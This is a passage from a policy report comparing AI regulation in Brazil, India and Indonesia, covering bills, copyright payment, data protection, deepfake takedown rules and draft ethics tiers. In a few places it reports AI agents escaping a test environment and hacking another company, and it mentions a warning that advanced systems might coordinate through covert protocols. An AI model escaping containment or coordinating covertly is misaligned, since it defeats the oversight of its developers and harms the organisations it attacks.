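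Unlike Vietnam's law, the bill exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, provided the work complies with consumer, environmental and data protection law. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment. If an AI system did the same in a São Paulo laboratory, the bill's duties on developers would probably not apply.

The jurists' draft made providers of high-risk systems pay for damage even without fault. The Senate dropped that rule, and the text it passed relies on existing law. In consumer cases, that still usually means liability without fault. In other cases, a judge could shift the burden of proof if the system's complexity made it too hard for the victim to prove her case.

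Fines could reach 2% of a company's revenue in Brazil, up to R$50 million (about $8.9 million) per violation, a formula taken from the country's data protection law. Any company with Brazilian revenue above R$2.5 billion would therefore face the same maximum. A company with $100 billion in worldwide revenue risks a fine of up to $7 billion for breaking a European ban, but roughly $9 million for breaking a Brazilian one. Regulators could also suspend a system, which would be a more serious threat to a large company.

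### What is European and what is Brazilian

| Matter | EU AI Act | Bill 2338 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition at work and in schools | Banned, apart from medical and safety uses | High-risk |
| Autonomous weapons | Outside the Act, which does not cover military systems | Banned |
| Main check on high-risk systems | Conformity assessment by the provider | Impact assessment on fundamental rights, with public conclusions |
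| Rights of affected people | Explanation of some high-risk decisions; further rights in the GDPR | Explanation, challenge and human review |
| Threshold for systemic risk | Presumed above 10^25 operations | No number |
| Copyright and training | Rights holders can opt out | Rights holders can opt out, and developers pay for what they use |
| Largest fine | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | 2% of Brazilian revenue, at most R$50 million |

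The bill took its risk categories largely from Europe. But while the EU Act works mainly like product safety law, Brazil's jurists wrote something closer to an anti-discrimination and consumer statute, starting with the people AI affects.

National authorities enforce most of the EU Act, so enforcement in Brazil would differ less from the EU's than Zanatta and Rielli suggest when they contrast a centralised European AI Office with Brazil's existing regulators. Under the bill, the National Data Protection Authority (ANPD) would coordinate a National System for AI Regulation and Governance, known as the SIA. The Central Bank would supervise AI in banks, the health agency Anvisa would supervise it in medicine, and the ANPD would make rules for parts of the economy with no regulator of their own. This arrangement uses staff who already know their industries, but a lender and a hospital could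 get quite different answers to the same question about explanations.

### The dispute over paying for training material

Payment for copyrighted works is the most distinctive and most contested part of the bill. Developers would have to publish a summary of the protected works they used. Rights holders could refuse to let developers train on their work. If their works were used in data mining or training for commercial AI, they would be entitled to payment, which they could negotiate collectively. Only rights holders resident in Brazil would qualify. Research bodies, museums, libraries and schools could use lawfully obtained works for non-commercial purposes without paying.

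The technology industry argues that this will push training abroad. The Rio Times' *Brazil A.I. Copyright Law Could Deter Investment, Critics Warn* reports that the software association ABES, agribusiness groups and others want Congress either to delete the copyright provisions or to adopt the European opt-out, which lets companies mine works commercially unless the owner objects. Japan allows commercial training and requires payment only when protected works show up in the output. In the United States it depends on fair use, a doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Critics also complain that the bill bases payment on "reasonableness" and "proportionality" without objective measures for either. They say firms would sell Brazilians products trained elsewhere, wasting much of the R$23 billion ($4.1 billion) that the government's 2024–2028 AI plan sets aside for computing infrastructure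 and Portuguese-language models, along with the Redata tax breaks for data centres.

Creators cite the same R$23 billion to argue the opposite, that the public investment is wasted if companies can take Brazilian songs, films and journalism without paying. The singer Marisa Monte led musicians in calling for clear rules, and Chico Buarque, Caetano Veloso and the actor Fernanda Torres signed a letter to senators. They want credit, fair payment and the power to refuse use of their work. Supporters add that companies could negotiate directly with rights holders in a supervised trial, and that Brazil's Superior Court of Justice has read copyright exceptions flexibly in the past.

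Neither side's figure helps much to answer the question. R$23 billion is the size of a public spending plan, not an estimate of what payments would cost developers or bring in for artists. Without such an estimate, it is hard to judge how many training projects the rule would drive away. The largest developers already train mostly outside Brazil.

The effect of the duty to pay depends largely on whether it covers models trained abroad and sold in Brazil. If it covers only training inside Brazil, the industry is right that companies have a reason to leave, and the artists would collect little from those that do. If it also covers models trained abroad, companies would gain nothing by moving their servers, but the ANPD or a court would have to establish what a foreign developer trained on.

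Deleting the chapter might not help the industry as much as it hopes either. Brazil's existing copyright law, which requires prior permission for nearly every use, would still apply to training. The bill, as Zanatta and Rielli describe it, would let developers use a work unless the owner refuses, but they would have to pay for it.

Deputies seem to be looking for a compromise. Demarest's *Artificial intelligence reignites debates in the Brazilian House of Representatives* (2026), a law firm briefing from March, identifies four points under discussion: summaries of training data instead of item-by-item lists, ways to opt out, payment, and protection against uses that compete unfairly with the original works.

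### How the bill stalled

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, set up a special committee in April, and Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro became its rapporteur. According to Data Privacy Brasil (2025), the committee held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September.

In December 2025 the executive sent Congress a second bill, which would create the SIA and formally make the ANPD its coordinator. Under Brazil's constitution, only the president may propose laws that give new duties to executive bodies, so a regulatory system that began with a senator's bill was open to challenge in court. The second bill addresses that weakness but gives deputies two texts to reconcile.

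Motta and Ribeiro then agreed on a final report on 19 May 2026 and a vote of the full Chamber on 27 May, but missed both dates. Lins (2026) reports in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* that on 9 June Motta ruled out a vote that week because Ribeiro's report was unfinished, other business was blocking the agenda and the Chamber had not reached an agreement with the Senate. Any change the deputies make sends the bill back to the Senate. By mid-July the vote had slipped until after the October elections. On 1 October, three days before the first round, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reported that the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it.

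While the main bill was stalled, deputies worked on smaller ones. In June the Chamber's science committee approved a bill on the rights of AI consumers that would require transparency, human review and bias audits, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). Demarest describes two other bills from February. One would centre national AI policy on fighting corruption and inequality. The other would require high-impact systems to obtain certification from the ANPD before operating in Brazil, which is stricter than anything in Bill 2338.

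President Lula won re-election in October, but voters also chose a more right-wing Congress, and that prospect created some urgency over technology bills. Aliel Machado, rapporteur of a separate bill on competition in digital markets, said that if Congress did not pass it now, it never would (Grandi, 2026, *Relator quer votar regulamentação das big techs ainda neste ano*). In November the government was focusing on betting, a debt relief programme and the big technology companies (Verenicz, 2026, *Lula corre contra o tempo para aprovar projetos*). The Chamber passed the competition bill in the first days of December, so deputies could still agree on rules for large technology companies when the government and Motta both pushed for them.

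The AI bill had not reached a vote by 5 December. Grandi (2026), in *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano*, reports that Motta has announced three weeks of intensive voting before the recess on 23 December, with the 2027 budget as a main priority. Approval before the new deputies take their seats on 1 February is possible but unlikely, since the report, the Chamber's vote and any return to the Senate would all have to fit into those three weeks.

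The bill would remain pending after this Congress ends, because the Chamber's rules preserve any proposal that came from the Senate. The special committee would dissolve, though, and the next president of the Chamber would have to appoint a new one, probably with a new rapporteur and members less friendly to regulation.

### Data protection and children

The strongest rules in force come from the General Data Protection Law, or LGPD, which Congress passed in 2018 and modeled on the European GDPR. A company needs a legal basis for using personal data, including for training AI, and must tell people how it uses their data. People can ask for a review of decisions that software makes on its own, but they cannot insist that a human carry it out, because President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that requirement in 2019. The applicant in Recife can therefore already demand a review of her rejection, but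 software may conduct it. Bill 2338 would add a right to human review.

In July 2024 the ANPD, which enforces the LGPD, used the law to order Meta to stop training generative AI on Brazilians' Facebook and Instagram posts, with a fine of R$50,000 for each day it failed to comply. The ANPD objected that Meta had an inadequate legal basis, had told users too little, had made it hard for them to refuse and was using children's data. It lifted the order at the end of August after Meta agreed to notify users, offer a simple way to object and exclude the data of people under 18 for the time being.

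The case shows what data protection law can and cannot do in place of an AI law. The ANPD acted within days of the new privacy policy taking effect and changed how one of the world's largest companies treated Brazilian users. But its power depended on personal data, so it could have done nothing under the LGPD about dangerous advice from a model trained on licensed text.

A 2025 statute on protecting children online, often called the Digital ECA, fills a small part of that gap. Since March 2026 it has applied to digital services that minors are likely to use, which can include chatbots. The ANPD also enforces this law. Companies must design their services to reduce risks such as sexual exploitation and encouragement of self-harm, and those that offer adult content must check users' ages rather than just ask. Fines can reach 10% of Brazilian revenue, again capped at R$50 million per violation.

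### Elections, medicine and telecoms

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court judges disputes and also writes detailed campaign rules. In February 2024 it required campaigns to label AI-generated content and banned deepfakes that help or harm a candidate, even if the person shown has agreed. It also banned campaigns from using chatbots to make voters think they are talking to the candidate. Candidates who break the deepfake ban can lose their registration or their office, which politicians fear much more than a fine. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) calls the court's demands for the 2026 elections immediate and severe, and contrasts them with the lack of a general law.

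The Federal Council of Medicine adopted its AI rules in February 2026, and they took effect on 26 August. According to TozziniFreire's summary of the main rules, AI may only support a doctor, who makes the final decision on diagnosis and treatment. It may not communicate a diagnosis, a prognosis or a treatment decision directly to a patient. Hospitals and clinics that build or buy AI must set up internal procedures to govern it. The council has authority over the medical profession, so its rules do not protect a patient who asks a general chatbot about her symptoms at home.

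The telecoms agency Anatel has set vaguer rules. Article 40 of its 2025 services regulation requires operators that use AI, for instance to manage networks, detect fraud or answer customers, to respect eight principles, including fairness, pluralism and explainability. The principles are formally binding, but an operator would struggle to tell from "pluralism" what its fraud detector must do. Anatel has also consulted on changing its oversight of AI so that it can monitor high-risk uses without adding paperwork for other uses.

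TozziniFreire counts the securities regulator, the CVM, among the authorities advancing AI regulation, but the CVM's July 2026 resolution only sets up an internal technology division and does not yet bind any company.

### The ANPD's sandbox

The ANPD is also preparing for the role the bill would give it. Three companies, chosen through a public call, are testing AI products in its regulatory sandbox with help from an AI centre at the University of São Paulo. Metatext makes Guardion.AI, a platform for securing autonomous agents. Synapse AI is developing a system to manage railways in real time. Prevvine Tecnologia makes STAIDOC, a medical tool that uses customised language models.

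The first cycle began on 18 March 2026, and the ANPD published its findings on 2 July. Metatext was using synthetic data (artificial records in place of real people's) to reduce risk. Synapse was replacing names and other identifiers with codes and working on the data in secure environments. Prevvine was having medical professionals assess its system with a tool called HarpIA. The clearest problem the ANPD reported was that the companies and the university needed to communicate better.

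These results are modest because the first cycle was meant to set up the test environments and list technical and legal difficulties. It could hardly have shown whether any of the products is safe. Later cycles, due to finish in December 2026, cover security, transparency and data governance. They should be more useful to the ANPD, particularly on Metatext's agents, since Bill 2338 has no specific rules for AI that acts on its own.

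## India: no AI law, but binding rules for platforms and data

India chose to regulate AI through existing authorities, whereas Brazil does so because its bill stalled. On 5 November 2025 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (the IT ministry) released guidelines that advised against a general AI law, and in December the government told the upper house of Parliament that India did not need one at that stage. Less than a year later the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on such a law, but it had not appeared by early December 2026.

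For now, India has voluntary principles for almost all AI and binding rules for online platforms, personal data and finance. A social network must remove a deepfake within three hours of an official order, but the company that trained the model used to make the deepfake has no general duty to test the model before release.

### The permission rule of March 2024

India briefly tried something much stricter. According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, the government told Parliament in April 2023 that it was not considering an AI law, but around the same time the IT ministry published a plan for a new Digital India Act that mentioned regulating high-risk AI. After almost a year of quiet, the ministry issued an advisory in March 2024, effective immediately, in which it told companies to get the government's permission before deploying certain AI models in India.

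The advisory was aimed at "under-tested" or unreliable models. It came after Google's Gemini chatbot angered ministers with its answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Startups and investors protested, and a minister said the rule was meant for large platforms. Two weeks after issuing the advisory, the ministry replaced it with one that dropped the permission requirement and asked companies to label such models as possibly unreliable.

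The original text did not explain how much testing was enough, which official would decide, or how long a decision could take. Every large language model is unreliable to some degree, so a strict reading would have covered all of them. Lawyers also doubted that an advisory could create a licensing system that no statute provided for. India therefore abandoned this very poorly designed requirement for approval before release. Its failure is weak evidence against better-designed schemes, such as the one in the American MONITOR Act, but it made licensing politically unacceptable in Delhi for two years.

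### Seven sutras from the central bank

The 2025 guidelines took longer to produce. A subcommittee under the government's principal scientific adviser wrote a draft, which the ministry published in January 2025. It drew more than 2,500 submissions. A new committee, chaired by the computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, then wrote the final text, the Government of India's *India AI Governance Guidelines*. Some later reports date the guidelines to 2026, probably because the government promoted them again at its AI Impact Summit that February.

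The committee built the text on seven principles, which it calls sutras, after the short aphorisms of Sanskrit literature. It adapted them from a report that a committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, had published in August 2025 for the financial sector. That report is known as FREE-AI, short for Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence. The sutras are:

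- trust is the foundation;
- people first;
- innovation over restraint;
- fairness and equity;
- accountability;
- understandable by design;
- safety, resilience and sustainability.

Most of these would fit in any country's AI ethics code, but the third is unusual. Under it, regulators should prefer responsible innovation to "cautionary restraint" where other things are equal. Evidence about a new kind of harm is often limited at first, so this rule could settle many early decisions. The committee also told regulators to give priority to "real and present harm" or threats to life, livelihood or well-being, and to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless necessary.

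The committee listed loss of control over AI systems as one of six categories of risk and warned that advanced systems might coordinate through covert protocols. It proposed human approval at critical decision points and, where machines act too fast for that, automatic circuit breakers like those in high-speed trading. These safeguards are for firms that use AI in power grids or markets. The guidelines do not set a computing threshold for powerful models or require their developers to look for dangerous abilities.

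### The argument that existing law is enough

The committee's main legal claim is that India's existing regulators should govern uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Someone who impersonates a person with a deepfake can already face charges under the Information Technology Act of 2000 (the IT Act) and the criminal code. Data protection law covers the use of personal data in training. On this view, a new statute would mostly repeat existing prohibitions and add paperwork.

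The committee also found cases where existing law may fall short. India bans prenatal sex determination because families have used it to abort girls. Someone could find out a foetus's sex by misusing an AI model that analyses radiology images, so the committee wants that law reviewed.

A more general problem is that it is unclear how the IT Act classifies AI developers, deployers and users. The Act protects an "intermediary", such as a social network or a telecoms company, from liability for what other people post, but only if the intermediary does not initiate the transmission, choose the recipient or modify the content. A chatbot writes its own answers, so its operator may not be protected. The committee thought that many generative systems would not qualify for the protection, and it recommended amending the Act to clarify the classification.

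It also proposed graded liability, where a party's responsibility depends on its function, the level of risk and the care it took. If a diagnostic tool missed a tumour, a developer that had tested the tool and documented its limits would owe less than a hospital that had ignored the warnings. This rewards care, but a patient could go uncompensated if everyone had been careful and the tool still failed. In that case, Vietnam's law would require the deployer of a high-risk system to compensate the victim first. India's version is only a recommendation. The central bank's committee had favoured companies more, urging tolerance towards one-off failures.

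The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official summary, concedes that voluntary frameworks lack legal enforceability and that users often have no accessible way to seek redress. The committee proposes starting with voluntary measures and making some of them mandatory as the industry matures. It also favours "techno-legal" tools, which build legal rules into software. One example is DEPA, an Indian system that passes a person's data to a model developer only with a digital consent token. The committee admitted that such tools can make models perform worse and do little to control what a model does after training.

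### The bodies that exist so far

The committee proposed a governance group to coordinate ministries and an expert committee to advise it, and asked for more resources for the existing AI Safety Institute. Both new bodies now exist, though the governance group looks rather different from the proposal.

| Body | What the committee proposed | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Governance Group | Small permanent body under the principal scientific adviser, with regulators as members | Set up on 13 April 2026 as the AI Governance and Economic Group, under the IT minister |
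| Technology and Policy Expert Committee | Specialists in AI, law, administration and security | Set up in April 2026 as an advisory body |
| AI Safety Institute | Testing, draft standards, advice and work abroad | Announced in January 2025; works through a network of institutions and has no power over companies |

Having the minister as chair may help the group get other ministries to act, but a minister is less independent than a scientist would have been. According to *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the other members include the scientific adviser, the chief economic adviser, several top civil servants and a representative of the national security secretariat. None of the members it names comes from a regulator, although the committee had suggested including the central bank, the competition authority and the data protection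 board.

Officials said the group would concentrate money on a few uses of AI in healthcare, agriculture and education, and look for results within 12 to 18 months (Aryan, 2026, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*). It was also to identify jobs at risk. The expert committee has members from academia, the technology industry and digital policy, and its role is only to advise (News On AIR, 2026, *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG*).

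The safety institute is the hardest of the three to assess. According to Zee Business' *India to take techno-legal path on AI, prioritise innovation over regulation*, Vaishnaw has called it a "virtual network" and contrasted it with countries that expect a law to ensure safety. In practice, a small centre coordinates work at universities and other institutions. The committee gave no figure for staff, but its request for adequate resources and a dedicated secretariat suggests that the institute lacked them in late 2025.

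The best public guide to the institute's funding is the budget of the IndiaAI Mission, the national programme to which it belongs. In March 2024 the cabinet approved about ₹10,372 crore (over $1 billion) for the mission. The whole "Safe and Trusted AI" strand received ₹20.46 crore (a little over $2 million), or about 0.2%. The strand has mainly funded research on topics such as detecting deepfakes, reducing bias and making a model forget particular data. This research is useful, but it is very different from the testing of frontier models that the British and American institutes do, and no Indian law obliges developers to give the institute access to their models.

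### What platforms must do about synthetic media

India's strictest AI rules came from an amendment to the Information Technology Rules of 2021, which the government can change without a vote in Parliament. The ministry published a draft in October 2025, and the final rules took effect on 20 February 2026, before the governance group or the expert committee existed. *AI laws and regulation in India*, a guide by the law firm CMS, calls them India's first binding obligations specific to AI and notes that they apply only to intermediaries.

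The rules cover audio, images and video that AI has created or altered so that they look authentic. The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) lists the exclusions: routine editing, changes that improve accessibility, and good-faith educational or design work. The definition of synthetic media also leaves out text, so a chatbot's false article about a politician does not count.

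Services that let people make synthetic media must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed a permanent identifier in the file. They must also try to stop users from making illegal material, including child abuse imagery, forged documents and deceptive depictions of real people. Platforms with more than five million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and label the content if it is. The draft would have required the label to fill at least a tenth of the image, but the ministry dropped that requirement after industry objected.

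### One deepfake, hour by hour

Suppose a fraudster makes a video in which the head of a large bank appears to recommend a fake investment scheme, and posts it on a large social network at 9 a.m. on a Monday. The rules treat the head of the bank like any other individual.

| Time | Event | What the platform must do |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9 a.m. | The fraudster uploads the video and declares it genuine | Check the declaration; label the video if it is synthetic |
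| 10 a.m. | A viewer reports the video as deceptive | Acknowledge within 24 hours and resolve the complaint within 36, by 10 p.m. on Tuesday |
| Noon | The banker complains that the video impersonates her | Remove it within two hours, by 2 p.m. |
| 1 p.m. | A court or an authorised official orders its removal | Remove it within three hours, by 4 p.m. |

The banker's own complaint is the fastest route. The two-hour limit, which used to be 24 hours, applies to complaints from people whose likeness someone has used in sexual images or impersonation. A fabricated video of a riot with no identifiable person in it would not qualify, and could stay up for 36 hours unless a court or an official intervened.

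The three-hour limit replaced one of 36 hours and applies to unlawful content of every kind. Speed clearly helps with a scam video, because most of the victims may lose their money on the first day. But three hours is too short for a platform to take legal advice on a satirical video of a minister or hear from the person who posted it. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in Delhi, objected that such deadlines leave no room for meaningful human review and will push platforms to remove too much.

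A platform that misses a deadline risks losing its immunity for what users post, which could expose it to lawsuits and prosecution over the content, but it faces no set fine. Losing immunity is a serious threat to a social network, but a company that sells an AI video generator may never have had it, and may argue that it is not an intermediary at all. The guidelines pointed out this uncertainty three months before the rules came into force, and the rules did not settle it.

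Someone dissatisfied with a platform's decision can appeal to a Grievance Appellate Committee, appointed by the central government, and can also go to court. On 2 July 2026 the Madras High Court told police in Tamil Nadu to promptly investigate the circulation of morphed images of an Indian woman living in Singapore. It treated the abuse as a violation of her constitutional right to privacy and dignity. The order also shows that the removal deadlines do little to help a victim who wants the perpetrator caught.

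The ministry published further draft amendments to the rules on 30 March 2026, according to Khaitan & Co's *Global AI Brief* (2026). Its proposal to keep labels visible for the whole length of a video was still pending in July, according to The Pioneer.

### Personal data: a law that is only partly in force

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 (the DPDP Act) has the broadest reach of India's binding rules. Vaishnaw told Parliament that the act covers AI apps and models, according to New Kerala's *AI Apps and Models Now Covered*. Companies must obtain consent for most uses of personal data, collect no more than they need and delete data on request. The largest fine is ₹250 crore, roughly $27 million, for failing to secure data.

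New Kerala also reports that the rules notified on 14 November 2025 made the Act fully operational. They did not do so at once, because the government set three dates:

- November 2025 for the Data Protection Board, which investigates breaches and imposes fines;
- November 2026 for "consent managers", registered services through which people can give and withdraw consent;
- May 2027 for nearly all duties of companies and rights of individuals.

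The guidelines rely on the data protection law to cover personal data in AI training, but that law does not yet bind the companies that do the training. Until May 2027, those companies are mainly subject to more limited rules from 2011, which protect passwords, health records and other sensitive data.

Even then the Act will leave a large gap for AI. It does not apply to personal data that people have made public themselves, which could include many social media posts. It also exempts research, as long as nobody uses the results to make decisions about particular people. The guidelines list the scope of both exemptions among the open questions. Brazil's data protection authority was able to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts within days, but an Indian board would first have to establish that the Act covered such posts.

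Companies can send personal data abroad unless the government restricts it. A Mumbai insurer that sends customer records to a model in the United States will need no assessment or approval, whereas a Vietnamese insurer has to file an assessment with the Ministry of Public Security. But the Indian government can block transfers to any country it names, and can set conditions on giving the data to foreign governments. It can also designate "significant data fiduciaries", usually companies that process large amounts of data or sensitive data. These companies will need annual audits and must check that their algorithms do not endanger people's rights, and the government can forbid them to send specified data out of India. A company planning a data centre cannot yet know how the government will use its powers over transfers.

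### Banks, and the only rule about frontier models

The financial regulators can impose duties on firms they already license. The FREE-AI report is non-binding advice to the central bank, but in February 2025 the securities regulator, SEBI, made brokers, funds and other regulated firms responsible for the AI tools they use, including tools they buy from suppliers. A broker is therefore responsible if a supplier's trading model leaks clients' data or misleads them.

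In June 2026 the Reserve Bank issued what may be India's first binding instruction about frontier AI. It gave banks and other regulated firms until 30 June to submit board-approved assessments of gaps in their defences against cyber risks from frontier AI. A July instalment of IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that a deputy governor publicly confirmed the advisories and referred to "Mythos-class" models. The term comes from Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that has strong hacking abilities and is available only to approved organisations.

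The instruction is sensible, because the central bank has authority over Indian banks but not over Anthropic. However, it applies only to the potential victims of attacks, not to AI developers. The same is roughly true of India's cyber incident rules, which since 2022 have given companies six hours to report attacks to CERT-In, the national response team. If an AI agent broke out of a laboratory in Bengaluru and hacked another company, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July, the incident would have to be reported to CERT-In within six hours. But no rule would have required the laboratory to check beforehand whether the agent could escape.

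### Is the light approach a good one?

The best argument for India's approach is that the country is more likely to gain from using AI widely than from building frontier models, and that European-style rules would burden the small companies that could help spread it. *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, a chapter of the government's annual Economic Survey, describes the frontier as highly concentrated in a few firms with the necessary capital, computing power, data and energy. A small company building a tool for farming advice or healthcare in regional languages, for instance, could not easily afford a European conformity assessment.

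Limited state capacity is another argument against a detailed AI law. India has no regulator for emerging technologies, and the guidelines acknowledge limits on regulatory capacity. A detailed law that nobody enforces could be worse than none, since honest firms would pay for compliance while others ignored it. Executive rules can also change quickly. India's synthetic-media rules took effect four months after the draft, while Brazil's AI bill has been in Congress for more than three years.

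But critics dislike the speed of this approach. The ministry that promotes AI also writes and amends the rules, chairs the coordinating group and funds the safety institute. It pays part of the computing costs of Indian model developers, partly in exchange for equity, so the state may become a shareholder in companies it has to regulate. The government also appoints the members of the Data Protection Board and can exempt its own agencies from the DPDP Act on grounds such as security and public order.

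People harmed by AI also have few remedies. In December 2025 the government confirmed that the guidelines create no independent audits, appeals or new oversight bodies, the news agency ANI reported. It argued that existing laws and sectoral regulators already provide the safeguards. That works for a bank customer, who can complain to a strong regulator, but much less well for a job applicant rejected by an employer's hiring software. The DPDP Act does not entitle that applicant to an explanation or a human review, both of which Brazil's Bill 2338 would provide. Fines under the Act go to the state, and once it is fully in force it will also remove an older provision that lets people claim compensation from companies that handle sensitive data negligently.

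The critics have a stronger case on independence than on the lack of a general law. Parliament could make the Data Protection Board independent and restore compensation without passing an AI act, and an AI act enforced by the same ministry would not solve the main problem.

### The turn towards legislation

The government's position began to change in spring 2026. In April, officials told Aryan that the governance group would push for a single legal framework covering anyone who offers AI in India, including developers of language models. In June, Vaishnaw reversed his position and said that a new law was needed because the IT Act dated from a different world. *Ashwini Vaishnaw calls for a new AI Law* (Azdhan, 2026) contrasts this with his 2023 reply to Parliament. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, agreed in July that the time had probably come for separate legislation.

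Frontier models seem to be a large part of the reason. Krishnan pointed out that the United States, once the most vocal opponent of AI regulation, now controls access to certain frontier models. According to IANS's *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026), the government wants a framework that addresses frontier risks and leaves startups room to work, without copying the EU or the United States.

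On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. He said it would focus on safety, but he dwelt mainly on deepfakes, as IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026) reports, and he said industry should take the main responsibility for the risks. On 23 October he said the risks had crossed a threshold that required a law, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026). He also called on the countries with the leading AI industries to agree on principles for evaluating the technology. EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) noted that he proposed no specific obligations and did not explain what had changed his mind.

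The month passed without a consultation paper. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026), published on 6 December, reports that the ministry attributed the delay to advances in AI models, at a time of international concern about AI and encryption. The explanation is plausible, since a paper drafted in October around deepfakes would have looked dated by December. The problem will persist, because models will keep advancing while the ministry consults.

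An AI law in India could take years, as the data protection law has. A government committee produced the first draft of that law in 2018, Parliament passed the Act in 2023, the rules followed in 2025, and companies' main duties begin in 2027. An AI law could move faster if ministers treated it as urgent, but Parliament has no bill before it, and the ministry can amend the IT Rules again in the meantime.

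## Indonesia: ethics guidance, an unsigned presidential regulation and the power to block

Indonesia has got further than India in drafting AI rules, but none of its drafts is in force. The Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs has prepared two presidential regulations, one setting out a national AI roadmap for 2026–2029 and the other on AI ethics. As far as public reports show, President Prabowo Subianto had signed neither by early December 2026. Until he does, the country's only general AI text is a non-binding ministerial circular from 2023.

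Yet in January 2026 the same ministry blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, nationwide for three weeks. The ministry did not need an AI law to do this, because a 2020 regulation lets it block almost any online service.

### From a circular to two drafts

Circular No. 9 of 2023 gives companies that develop or use AI guidance on respecting values such as transparency, security and accountability. Because it is only guidance, the ministry cannot penalise companies for ignoring the circular, but still relies on it. In October 2026, answers from Meta's chatbot added to suspicions that platforms were restricting posts about forest fires. According to Antara News' *Indonesia urges platforms to disclose AI, algorithm practices* (2026), the ministry said it had never requested such restrictions, asked Meta for clarification and urged AI developers to follow the circular.

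The ministry published a white paper on a national roadmap in 2025 and then began turning it into regulation. Officials first spoke of finishing in 2025, then in early 2026. In February, *Indonesia's AI regulatory ambitions will face enforcement realities* (Kuniawan, 2026) described the ethics regulation as 90% complete and awaiting the president's signature. That was optimistic, since the deputy minister, Nezar Patria, did not announce until 28 July that the ministries had finished reviewing the roadmap and ethics rules, according to MLex's *Indonesia to pursue AI law after presidential regulation lays groundwork* (2026).

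Seven weeks later Nezar was again describing the ethics rules as something the government was preparing, according to Antara News' *AI Roadmap designed for 5-year period to track tech change* (2026). In November the ministry was still preparing regulation, by then citing attacks by AI agents as a reason (CNN Indonesia's *Antisipasi Serangan Agen AI, Komdigi Siapkan Regulasi* (2026)). Prabowo told a summit of ASEAN and Japan that month that AI must stay under human control (Putra's *Di KTT ASEAN-Jepang, Prabowo Tekankan AI Harus dalam Kendali Manusia* (2026)). So the president seems to agree with the ministry's main principle, and the reason for the delay is unclear.

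### A roadmap for using AI

The two drafts have different purposes. The roadmap sets out how ministries and regional governments should adopt AI, above all in the president's priority programmes. In it, the government promises a "sovereign AI fund", run mainly by the state wealth fund Danantara, and tax incentives for researchers, according to the Reuters report *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programs* (Widianto, 2026). The government also estimates in the roadmap that AI could add 12%, or $366 billion, to GDP by 2030. Meta, IBM and Microsoft contributed to the draft, according to Wahyudi Djafar, a technology analyst who wrote parts of it.

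The largest test would be the $15 billion free school meals programme, where AI would design regional menus, monitor kitchen hygiene, forecast demand, detect irregularities and combine health data to give early warning of emergencies. The programme badly needs better oversight, because tens of thousands of children suffered food poisoning in 2025 and its head was fired and arrested in June 2026. But using AI to identify dirty kitchens will help only if someone then closes them. Derwin Suhartono, a professor of AI in Jakarta, told Reuters that the government's execution was so far "all rhetoric".

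### What the ethics draft would require

The ethics draft is the one that would affect companies. According to a law firm article on Mondaq, a legal briefing website, the version of 27 January 2026 covers "AI business actors", including data providers, developers, system providers, operators and firms in particular sectors. It gives them all largely the same tasks, whereas Vietnam and the EU divide duties between the provider and the deployer.

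The draft sorts uses of AI into three tiers:

| Tier | Test | What falls in it |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | The use threatens users' safety and human rights | Real-time face recognition in public places without a legal basis; social scoring that decides access to services |
| High risk | The system uses specific personal data, or may significantly affect rights, safety, jobs, health, education, policing, access to finance or "other sensitive areas" | Any system that uses health, biometric, genetic, criminal, children's or personal financial data |
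| Low risk | Minimal or no threat to human rights or public safety | Chatbots that give office hours; most shopping recommendations |

Companies would mainly assess themselves, checking for bias, privacy problems, social risks and unclear responsibility for decisions. The relevant ministry could forward complaints about a system to the company to handle. Ministries would report regularly on their own sectors and run a shared monitoring system, but the draft does not specify its technical requirements. The communications ministry could set up a National AI Ethics Forum. After the president signs, ministries and sector bodies would have up to two years to prepare, so a signature in December 2026 would give them until December 2028, a year before the roadmap ends.

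Nezar's account in August sounded stricter. Kurniawan (2026), in *Indonesia's AI rules to target risks from autonomous systems*, quotes him as saying that developers of high-risk systems would have to assess risks from the design stage, disclose information about their models, notify users and label AI-generated content. Systems that affect the public would need meaningful human oversight and algorithms that auditors can examine. The ministry may have toughened the text after January, or Nezar may have described its ethical expectations as duties. It won't be clear which until the government publishes a final version.

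Under the proposed tiers, a system in the school meals programme that combines pupils' health records would be high-risk on two grounds, because it uses both children's data and health data. One government body would operate it and another would monitor it, and the main check would be a self-assessment. A companion draft would also require government bodies to report AI risks such as misuse of biometrics, intellectual property violations and deepfakes. This would be useful, but it depends on agencies reporting their own failures.

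### Unclear tiers, overlapping duties and no enforcer

Kuniawan reports that experts broadly welcome the framework but object to unclear definitions of risk, overlapping compliance requirements and unresolved enforcement authority.

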